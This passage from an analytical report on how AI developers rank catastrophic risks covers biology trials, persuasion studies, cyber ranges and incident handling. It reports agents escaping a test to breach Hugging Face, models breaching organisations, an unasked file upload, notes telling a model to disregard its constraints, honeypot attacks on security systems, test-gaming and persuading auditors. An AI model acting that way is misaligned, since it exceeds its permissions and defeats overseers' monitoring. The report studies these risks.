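The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) succeeded.

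Taken alone, that result lowers the priority of the scenario in which a chatbot coaches a beginner to make a pathogen. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is statistically compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6, which would change the internet group's 6.6% to between 1.6% and 17%.

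Other measurements were more favourable to the models. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. However, the models often produced wrong DNA sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

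Developers still put safeguards on biology, partly because the trial tested beginners, who may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next. A trained biologist could get more from the same model, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is about teams with that kind of expertise. The models have also changed since 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

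*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes some of the tests that OpenAI reported in November 2026. In one, the model had to predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments. In another, it carried out as much of a simulated laboratory procedure as it could by itself. A trial of novices using a chatbot doesn't measure these abilities, which are closer to a researcher's than a tutor's.

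OpenAI also could not have waited for the trial's result, which appeared in February 2026. It began to strengthen its biological safeguards in June 2025, the month the trial started, because its models were approaching the High threshold.

A sceptic can reply that the trial was in some ways too easy. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to acquire materials in secret, so even a large effect would have left most steps of an attack untested. The safeguards may also achieve less than they seem to. RAND's researchers found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, had abilities comparable to those of frontier models, and that removing their protections was cheap and "pretty trivial". This weakens the case for relying on one company's filters, but it does not reduce the underlying danger. If anything, it gives a developer more reason to care about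 later safeguards, such as checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

### When a better persuader is a catastrophe

Researchers have measured persuasion far more precisely than biological uplift. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. The team added a follow-up survey after publication.

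In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved opinions about 13 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points further than the neutral chat. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Coaching from the same AI did not measurably improve their results.

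The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

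These results are still very far from mass death. The AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers, whereas a propagandist has to find people willing to argue with a stranger for 15 minutes.

It is generous to assume that one point on the opinion scale equals one percentage point of the vote among the people reached. On that assumption, a campaign that reached a tenth of the electorate would gain roughly 1.3 percentage points of the vote on the day and 0.2 ten months later. That could decide a close election, but the experiments don't test whether anything catastrophic would follow.

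The answer changes if the target is one person instead of an electorate. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned AI could try to persuade the people who audit it. An effect that lasts an afternoon might be enough to get a safety check waived, and the auditor would already be paying attention. Persuasion here is a step toward loss of control, which makes the same 13 points more worrying. We still can't tell from the experiments how well an AI would persuade a trained auditor who expects to be manipulated.

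This suggests that persuasion may be worth testing as an ability even where it doesn't warrant its own entry on the list. OpenAI, which dropped persuasion from its list in 2025, could measure it as part of the risk model for undermining safeguards. People who want mass persuasion listed separately can argue instead that the companies controlling the most persuasive systems could decide which causes those systems argue for. That argument is about concentrated power, which the experiments don't test.

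### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models. It studies cyberattacks with *ranges*, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. Its results changed quickly during 2026.

| Reported | Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
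| May | The Last Ones | A newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems | The same newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy, a better-protected company network | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, would take a person about 20 hours. No model had finished it before April. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy was harder in an important way, because its designers had not planted any route for an attacker to find. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

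The bottleneck in the blackout scenario was skilled labour, and the ranges test whether AI can supply it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run as $168. At that price, 400 attempts would cost about $67,000, which a successful extortion gang could afford. If the result carried over to real companies, the gang would no longer need more experts.

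There are good reasons to doubt that the result carries over fully to real networks. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the test network had automatic protection but no security staff to notice an attack and respond. A configuration error also gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, although Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, notes that they still had no login credentials. The test therefore doesn't establish that they could have got in from outside. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, cautions that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

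But Haigh also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI calls its December findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because larger budgets or better tools could improve the models' performance. Safeguards also reassure only temporarily. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, and it has since measured a smaller gap.

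Some people thought the alarm about Mythos was overdone, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). Although this is a fair criticism of how Anthropic presented its model, it is a poor reason to give cyberattacks less priority, since the danger is no smaller when two companies have models with the same abilities.

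Results from the ranges have raised the estimate for one link in the chain but have not changed the others. Manual control of the grid is no more or less reliable than it was in April. A developer that takes both facts seriously would tighten its own safeguards now and ask electricity companies to run the exercise that AISI cannot.

### Acting when a test cannot rule out danger

Sometimes the evidence worries a developer's staff but doesn't prove that a model has crossed the threshold for a dangerous ability. The company can then announce that it "cannot rule out" the ability and apply the stronger rules as though the model has it. This reverses the burden of proof, because staff then need good evidence that the model lacks the ability before they relax those rules.

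OpenAI made such a decision about Astra on 7 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded from a few days of tests and from expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, monitored all work in which Astra acted as an agent, and planned to have outside bodies test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

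On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI said that Astra did meet the threshold. By then it had better evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known software flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI's staff built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also watched it turn new flaws in a hardened browser and operating system into working attacks.

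When the possible harm is catastrophic, waiting for proof that a model is dangerous usually costs more than adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose the safeguards and delay cost $100 million, and releasing a dangerous model without them would cause $20 billion in damage on average. The safeguards are worth paying for if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.5%. A test that leaves a 5% chance is far from proof, but 5% is ten times that threshold.

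These decisions can move a risk up a company's priorities within days. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that early evidence about Astra had added urgency to its work on monitoring, alignment and containment. It also cited a recent security incident, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change was due to the tests. Either way, staff moved to work on a grave risk that was already on the list, which is the opposite of drift toward minor concerns. OpenAI has not disclosed whether those staff came from its biology work or from something less important.

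The method becomes less useful as tests get too easy. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in a set of hacking tests on every attempt. Once a model gets full marks, the test can't show the upper limit of its ability, and "cannot rule out" becomes the default conclusion for every new model. If that happened in several risk categories at once, a company would have all of them on high alert, with no guidance about which needed its staff most.

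It also works only where somebody has already written a threshold, so it does nothing about gradual disempowerment, for which no developer has one.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

In survey experiments reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), apocalyptic warnings about AI did not reduce people's concern about its present problems. The experiments tested an objection that critics of catastrophic-risk lists often raise, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes put the number of participants at 10,800 and said they consistently gave priority to current threats such as bias, misinformation and job losses, as quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi concluded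 that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

This is good evidence against one version of the complaint, that public worry is limited and frightening headlines use it up. But Hoes and Gilardi measured public opinion, so their findings don't settle what happens inside a company, where the two concerns can compete for the same staff and budget.

Their main result also runs in the opposite direction from drift, in which concern about present harms would displace concern about catastrophes. A preprint by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) may be more relevant. They argue that AI messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise public concern more than messages about extinction do. The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, and the study examines how to win public engagement, not which risks are worse. But if they are right, a company that follows public concern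 will hear much more about lesser harms, even if no one has stopped worrying about large ones.

### Which results to trust, and for how long

A model that recognises a test may deliberately fail or behave well, but it can't fake an attack that it is unable to carry out. Successful attacks that raise a risk's priority are therefore harder to explain away than failures or good behaviour that lower it. For example, OpenAI ran "honeypot" tests in which a model facing a very hard hacking task could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, as OpenAI believes, but a model that had recognised the test would also have scored zero.

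Reassuring results also go out of date sooner. In April AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. By December two other models had taken over a hardened network in every completed run. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the Zero Energy range took five months to prepare and that models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI had estimated in February that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would have more than doubled while the range was being prepared. A developer that lowers a risk's priority because a model failed a test should set a date to repeat the test.

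The three kinds of experiment also differ greatly in how much time and money they take. A cyber run takes a day or two and costs a few hundred dollars, so AISI can repeat it for each new model. The biology trial needed 153 people for eight weeks, and its results appeared six months after it ended, by which time developers had released newer models. A computer can run most of OpenAI's November biology tests, so they are quick to repeat, but they leave out the hands-on work at which the novices failed. Within a single risk, testers therefore tend to learn most about the steps they can simulate.

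Ease of testing doesn't fully explain which risks developers prioritise, since persuasion is among the easiest abilities to measure and OpenAI still leaves it off its list. It distorts priorities more when a danger has no convenient experiment. A cyber team can support a request for more money with a chart of rising scores, while someone worried about gradual disempowerment has only an argument, and may fail to get staff even if the argument is right.

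A developer could reduce this bias by reserving part of its research budget for the least-tested link in its model of each grave risk, including risks not yet on its list, and accepting cruder evidence for those links. For gradual disempowerment, researchers could compare how much influence ordinary people keep in countries whose governments rely on oil revenue and in countries whose governments rely on taxpayers. This would be weaker evidence than twelve clean runs on a simulated network, but it would address a question that can't be answered by testing a model.

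## Incidents in real use

Incidents can expose steps that nobody had written into a risk model, whereas researchers can run experiments only on steps they have thought of. Incidents also test a company's actual defences, including how quickly its staff react. But because they involve victims and attract press coverage, they are the evidence most likely to shift attention toward the most recent failure.

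### From an alert to an entry

Developers learn of incidents in several ways. Automatic monitors read a model's actions and written reasoning and alert staff to anything suspicious. Investigators look into accounts that seem to belong to criminals or spies. Employees report odd behaviour, and outsiders sometimes notice it before the company does. OpenAI also searches for failures it has no name for yet. Its alignment blog describes using AI models to find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, judge whether ChatGPT caused this, and sort the results into common themes.

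Someone then has to decide what the incident is evidence of. Many incidents require only repairing a filter or closing an account. If one reveals an ability, an actor or a weak defence that a risk model left out, staff should revise the risk model, and perhaps the tests and safeguards that depend on it. New entries on the list are much rarer, because the harm must also meet the company's criteria for inclusion.

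OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that staff saw while trying out a model built for very long tasks, and that tests before release had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began to monitor whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. The list of risks stayed the same. This is probably the usual result of a well-handled incident, and outsiders who read only the framework would not see the changes.

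### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a very hard hacking test escaped from their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They did this without being told to, to look for what they needed to pass the test.

OpenAI had seen warning signs about six weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 4 July, heavy agent activity took down an internal service. The security team opened an incident, closed the weaknesses it found and let the tests resume, but the leaders responsible did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. By 11 July, agents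 were in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

The failure was partly that OpenAI misclassified the July outage, handling it as a security fault in one service even though people at the company had the important observation in May.

The same thing happened on a larger scale after the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) presented it as a sign that capable models pose serious cybersecurity risks. A day later, Fortune (2026) covered it as a misalignment problem. OpenAI took longer to reach that view. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company says it first understood the breach "primarily as a security issue" and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

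The label matters because it changes who the attacker is in the risk model. In a risk model of a cyberattack, the attacker is usually a criminal group or a state, and the developer defends against it by training models to refuse requests and by monitoring accounts. Neither defence helps when no person has asked for the attack. If OpenAI had kept to its first reading, it could have only repaired the service and strengthened the test environment. Its second reading gave it reasons to change how it trains models too. It now rewards them more for reporting that a task is broken or impossible, and is teaching them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

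OpenAI's data support the second reading. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so the trouble came mostly from agents that kept trying when they could not solve a task.

The computer scientist Cal Newport disagrees, arguing that these systems are designed to get round network restrictions and break into servers in such a test, so there was no "rogue" agent, only sloppy work by OpenAI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls it a "textbook-perfect" case of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers did not intend. In both accounts the agents were trying to do their task, but the accounts differ on whether going far beyond its intended limits counts as misalignment or as the predictable result of poorly built restrictions.

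The agents' written reasoning is evidence against Newport on this point. Some noted that Hugging Face was probably out of bounds and carried on, while others called the activity unethical and refused to join in. They would have had little reason to write this if they had understood the attack as part of the assignment. But Newport is right that OpenAI was sloppy. In the test, it did not use the instructions and software from its public products, which it later found could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also wasn't running the monitors that read a model's reasoning. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

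That explanation shows that the rule was circular, because the company monitored a model closely only if it already believed the model was dangerous. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they must pause the activity.

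OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", transferred staff to security, safety and alignment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company was monitoring frontier models in most internal and external settings and had come to believe that developers should train such models without live internet access.

The incident did little damage. Agents obtained some private data and credentials, and nobody is known to have been hurt. The harm was far below OpenAI's severity floor, and a company ranking incidents by losses would have put it below an ordinary month of online fraud. But OpenAI treated it as evidence about losing control of AI, and shifted effort toward one of the most serious risks it studies. This is strong evidence against the idea that incidents always lead a company to focus on lesser harms.

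The breach was only one cause of OpenAI's response. OpenAI was also worried about Astra's hacking ability at the time, and Mowshowitz thinks misalignment in OpenAI's upcoming models may have been the main reason. He quotes Sam Altman as saying that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI also said it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework, which it has since been rewriting.

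### Anthropic's breaches and the espionage campaign

In July 2026 Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed a similar failure, in which Claude models breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. The incidents went back to April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says that the company halted external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment risk in August, although the timing doesn't prove that the breaches were the reason.

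These cases make it less likely that the Hugging Face breach was one company's bad luck, because two developers with separate training programmes both found that a model in a badly sealed test might attack outsiders. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported misalignment incidents, again months late.

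In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers directed Claude against about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* attributes the attacks to a group backed by the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. Claude also exaggerated some findings and made others up, which Anthropic saw as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Some outside security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical detail for anyone to check its account.

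If the account is right, it weakens the assumption in many risk models that a state's hackers gain little from AI because they are already skilled. Skilled people are scarce and expensive, so a state that can hand most of the work to a model can attack more targets with the same staff. An analyst would therefore need to add states to a scenario written for criminal gangs and raise the expected number of attempts.

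After finding that a foreign government was apparently using its product for espionage, Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the victims and improved its detection. But version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect eight months later, has no threshold for cyberattacks. Even such a vivid incident did not lower Anthropic's bar for adding a subject to its main list.

### Fraud and mental distress

Most misuse investigations concern smaller crimes. Someone uses a model to write a fake investment offer or run several romance scams at once, and the developer closes the account. In an October 2025 report on malicious uses of its models, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals used it to run them. That ratio is reassuring, but it doesn't measure money lost or saved, and one successful fraud can cost more than many correct warnings save.

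Fraud cases can still inform the list. In the blackout scenario, the bottleneck was a shortage of skilled criminals. If investigators find small gangs using AI to run hundreds of frauds at once, this suggests the shortage is easing, even though each fraud is minor. The cases then belong in the cyberattack risk model as evidence about one step, and fraud does not need its own entry on the list.

Cases of mental distress put more pressure on developers to expand the list. In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. That October the company published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million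 weekly users, those shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress, because any group of 800 million people includes many who are in crisis.

OpenAI then expanded its standard tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm, to include emotional reliance on the chatbot and other mental-health emergencies. These baseline product tests are separate from the Preparedness Framework, whose three Tracked Categories stayed the same. When Altman mentioned mental health while advertising for a head of preparedness two months later, the concern was part of the company's routine testing but not on its catastrophic-risk list.

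Critics can reasonably see this as drift. Lawsuits and news coverage put constant pressure on a company to deal with distressed users, while a pandemic that has not happened leads to no lawsuits. OpenAI's general policy may add to the pressure. *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company mitigates each risk "according to its impact and how much we can affect it today". The second criterion favours present harms, because staff can change how a chatbot replies to a suicidal user and see within weeks whether the replies improve, but they cannot observe a pandemic they prevented.

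The other reading is that OpenAI was responding properly to harm on a very large scale. Suppose better replies prevented one death a week for every 100,000 users who showed signs of suicidal intent. With 1.2 million such users, that would be 12 lives a week, or about 620 a year. The biosecurity experts' median forecast was a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, which works out at 300 expected deaths a year if the epidemic kills 100,000 people. On those figures the mental-health work would be worth more than removing the whole epidemic risk, and an AI company can remove only part of it. If the epidemic killed ten million people, the expected toll would be 30,000 a year, and work on the epidemic risk would be worth more.

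The second reading fits the public evidence better, because OpenAI put the new tests beside the list without changing the list itself. The list was therefore not diluted, but displacement is harder to rule out. OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows a community safety report and new protections for teenagers on 30 October 2026, and a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads ten days later. Both kinds of work were evidently going on, but the page doesn't show how many people worked on each.

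Concerns about ordinary harms and catastrophic risks also overlap more than the argument about drift implies. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports on new models, resigned in 2026 because he thought AI companies were not careful enough. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson's worries were "mundane" and that Robinson was not especially concerned about existential risk. Someone concerned mainly with ordinary harms can notice careless habits that would also make a catastrophe more likely.

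### What public databases count

The AI Incident Database, the best-known public registry of AI failures, held 1,361 incidents at one count in 2026. Volunteers and editors build it largely from news reports, and many recent entries concern scams that use a faked voice or video of a real person.

One common harm can easily dominate an incident database. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of court cases in which someone relied on citations that an AI model had made up. He added 35 cases in one week in 2026. At that rate, he would add as many cases in about nine months as the entire AI Incident Database contains. Invented citations are also unusually easy to find, because opposing lawyers have good reason to look for them and judges often describe them in public rulings, whereas a victim of a romance scam may tell nobody.

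Such a database would typically count the Hugging Face breach as one incident, the same as a single fake video, so a developer that ranked risks by the number of entries would put the breach near the bottom. An empty category isn't reassuring either, because the category for a catastrophe with a 1% chance each year would probably stay empty for decades.

Incident databases are more useful for finding out how harm happens than for their totals. An analyst can read the entries and ask which incidents would have been disastrous with a more capable model or a less fortunate victim.

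### OpenAI's rule for publishing misalignment

In September 2026 OpenAI adopted a rule for disclosing misalignment incidents, after outsiders caught it keeping one quiet. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German software wiki that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. It said it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question" and had therefore reported it mainly in research papers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*.

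Under OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff establish what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company. They then put the case on one of three tracks. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the targets as six business days for cases ready to publish and twelve for those that need a little more investigation. Complex cases have no fixed timetable.

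OpenAI gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. These criteria select for novelty, so a single unexpected behaviour might qualify, but another case of a model inventing a fact does not.

IT-Online describes the first six published cases. In one, a user asked for a list of large lakes with a source that could be opened in a browser. The model worked out the right answer with a short program, then uploaded its own file to the internet, without asking, to have something to cite. Nobody was harmed, and a filter based on frequency or damage would have discarded the case. Yet the model had taken an unauthorised action outside its working environment to meet the literal terms of a task, as the agents did on a far larger scale at Hugging Face. In another case, an unreleased model added instructions to its own notes,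 including one to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 such notes.

A novelty filter keeps common failures from filling a list, but it doesn't measure severity, so a strange but trivial case can rank above a familiar and dangerous one. A second breach like the one at Hugging Face would no longer involve a new mechanism. OpenAI could still publish it as a meaningful change if it were larger or harder to stop, but the company's own employees would make that judgement.

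The reports also omit the total number of cases from which the incidents were drawn. Twenty-seven altered notes would be far more alarming out of a thousand than out of ten million. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's warning that the cases don't reflect how often misalignment occurs. An outside analyst can use the reports to add a step to a risk model but not to estimate how likely that step is.

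Reports on the gravest incidents are also likely to take the longest to publish. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the track for large investigations, which has no deadline. OpenAI has a fair reason for not setting one, since it may need to warn victims and let them repair their systems before it publishes anything. But other developers could be running the same risk in the meantime, and a short early notice of the mechanism would help them without revealing how to repeat the attack. OpenAI says it wants to work out more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. Separate legal duties to report incidents may also force some of these decisions.

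### A real pathway and an unknown worst case

Since July 2026, sceptics can no longer argue that too many unlikely steps would be needed for an AI agent to break out of a test and attack a stranger's computers, because every step has happened. Once an incident has shown that a risk is possible, the debate can move on to how often it will happen and what would stop it.

How bad an accident could be is a separate matter from how often it happens. A laboratory worker who tears a glove may catch an infection that goes no further, or a virus that spreads around the world. Careful records of torn gloves would show how often gloves tear, but not how far a virus could travel, because that depends on the virus.

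At Hugging Face, the agents were trying to pass a test, and they took what seemed likely to help. Agents with the same access but a different aim might have destroyed data or stayed hidden for months. To judge how much harm such agents could do, OpenAI has to know what other aims its models might develop and what they could reach with that access, and it can't learn either from a list of what these agents stole.

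## Analyses from governments and outside researchers

A developer can't learn everything it needs from its own tests and incidents. Intelligence agencies know more about which groups want weapons and how much progress they have made, and academics don't have to meet a release date. Their work can influence a catastrophic-risk list through laws that require the company to assess a risk, or through advice the company is free to ignore. Laws have visibly changed which risks developers list, while advice has mostly changed tests, safeguards and the wording of thresholds.

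### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. The Act defines these risks and gives some examples, but it has no fixed list. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a process companies can follow to show they are meeting this duty. Signing the Code is voluntary. According to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), most Western developers supported it or said they would sign, and only one of the largest companies refused.

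A company that signs must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The company must then look for other risks, starting by compiling possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a set of examples that includes major accidents, public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment and concentration of power. It must also consider outside information, including research literature, incident databases, forecasts, and anything relevant from the EU's AI Office (which supervises these companies), its scientific panel, or other bodies that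 the AI Office endorses for this purpose.

Staff then compare each candidate with the legal definition. A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products that other firms build on the model. Features such as speed, irreversibility, and the ability of a few people to cause disproportionate harm also count in favour of inclusion. For each remaining risk, staff write scenarios, test the model and estimate the danger.

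This process has no minimum number of deaths. Its requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced models excludes some of the risks that a severity floor excludes elsewhere, but it filters by novelty rather than size. For example, emotional dependence on chatbots is a public health risk that could spread widely, but people also became attached to much weaker models, so a company could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities. Concentration of power is harder to exclude, because a coup of the kind that Davidson and colleagues describe would need highly capable models, and a secret loyalty in one model could spread to every institution that used it.

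OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, its public summary of how it meets the Code, lists the Code's four risks and no others. It doesn't explain why OpenAI left out concentration of power. Companies must document their search for other risks in reports to the AI Office, but the public gets only summaries, so outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI searched carefully and found nothing or hardly searched.

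### How the EU arrived at four risks

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, with comments from about 1,000 companies, researchers and campaign groups. Their first draft, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks: the current four, automated AI research, and large-scale discrimination. The final text treats automated research as a possible source of loss of control. It no longer lists discrimination, and that change was more contentious.

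The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) divided the list into "selected" risks, which companies had to assess, and "additional risks for consideration". Torchio and Goodger say this draft made assessing discrimination optional, while the law firm Gilbert + Tobin says the third draft moved fundamental rights out of the core definition. Assessing discrimination was certainly optional by 18 March 2025, when the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, published its objection to the third draft.

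CDT pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the AI Act itself gives harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as examples of what these models can do. It thought the experts had read the Act too narrowly. Other critics accused the experts of putting corporate interests before human rights. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, industry groups largely considered the Code too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought the experts had given in to technology companies.

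The final version of the Code, published in July 2025, no longer has an optional list. Companies must now search for other risks, a step they could skip when those risks were only "for consideration". Four risks are still on every company's list automatically, while all others have to pass a test that the company itself carries out. Torchio and Goodger welcome the change, but they are only partly right that the Code no longer distinguishes between systemic risks.

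The experts kept the automatic list short because they wanted the duties to apply only to risks specific to the frontier of AI capabilities. In a statement on the final text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the European Commission to make this clear and said they had written the text for about 5 to 15 companies. Discrimination, for example, is not specific to frontier models, because a bank's ten-year-old credit software can also discriminate, and other EU laws already cover it.

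The drafting therefore moved the list toward graver harms, but this isn't strong evidence that severity was the motive. A shorter list also costs less to comply with, so a company that wanted less regulation would have asked for discrimination to come off the list, as would a researcher who wanted more attention to pandemics. Torchio and Goodger cite a finding by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, that industry had privileged access to meetings with the Commission.

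Pressure to lengthen the EU's list continues. Torchio and Goodger want the AI Office to add new kinds of fundamental-rights risk, including discrimination, in its review of the Code, due by 2027. The experts were more worried that the text would go out of date. They asked for a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases, and warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to watch the frontier of AI development and work out what it meant for the Office. If they are right, the list could miss a danger that emerged in 2026, even if it summarised the fears of 2025 well.

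### The definitions in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The state later amended it to match California's more closely, and it takes effect in January 2027.

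| Text | Smallest harm that counts | How the harm must come about |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading control |
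| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | Weapons of the same four kinds, or serious crimes by a model without meaningful human intervention |
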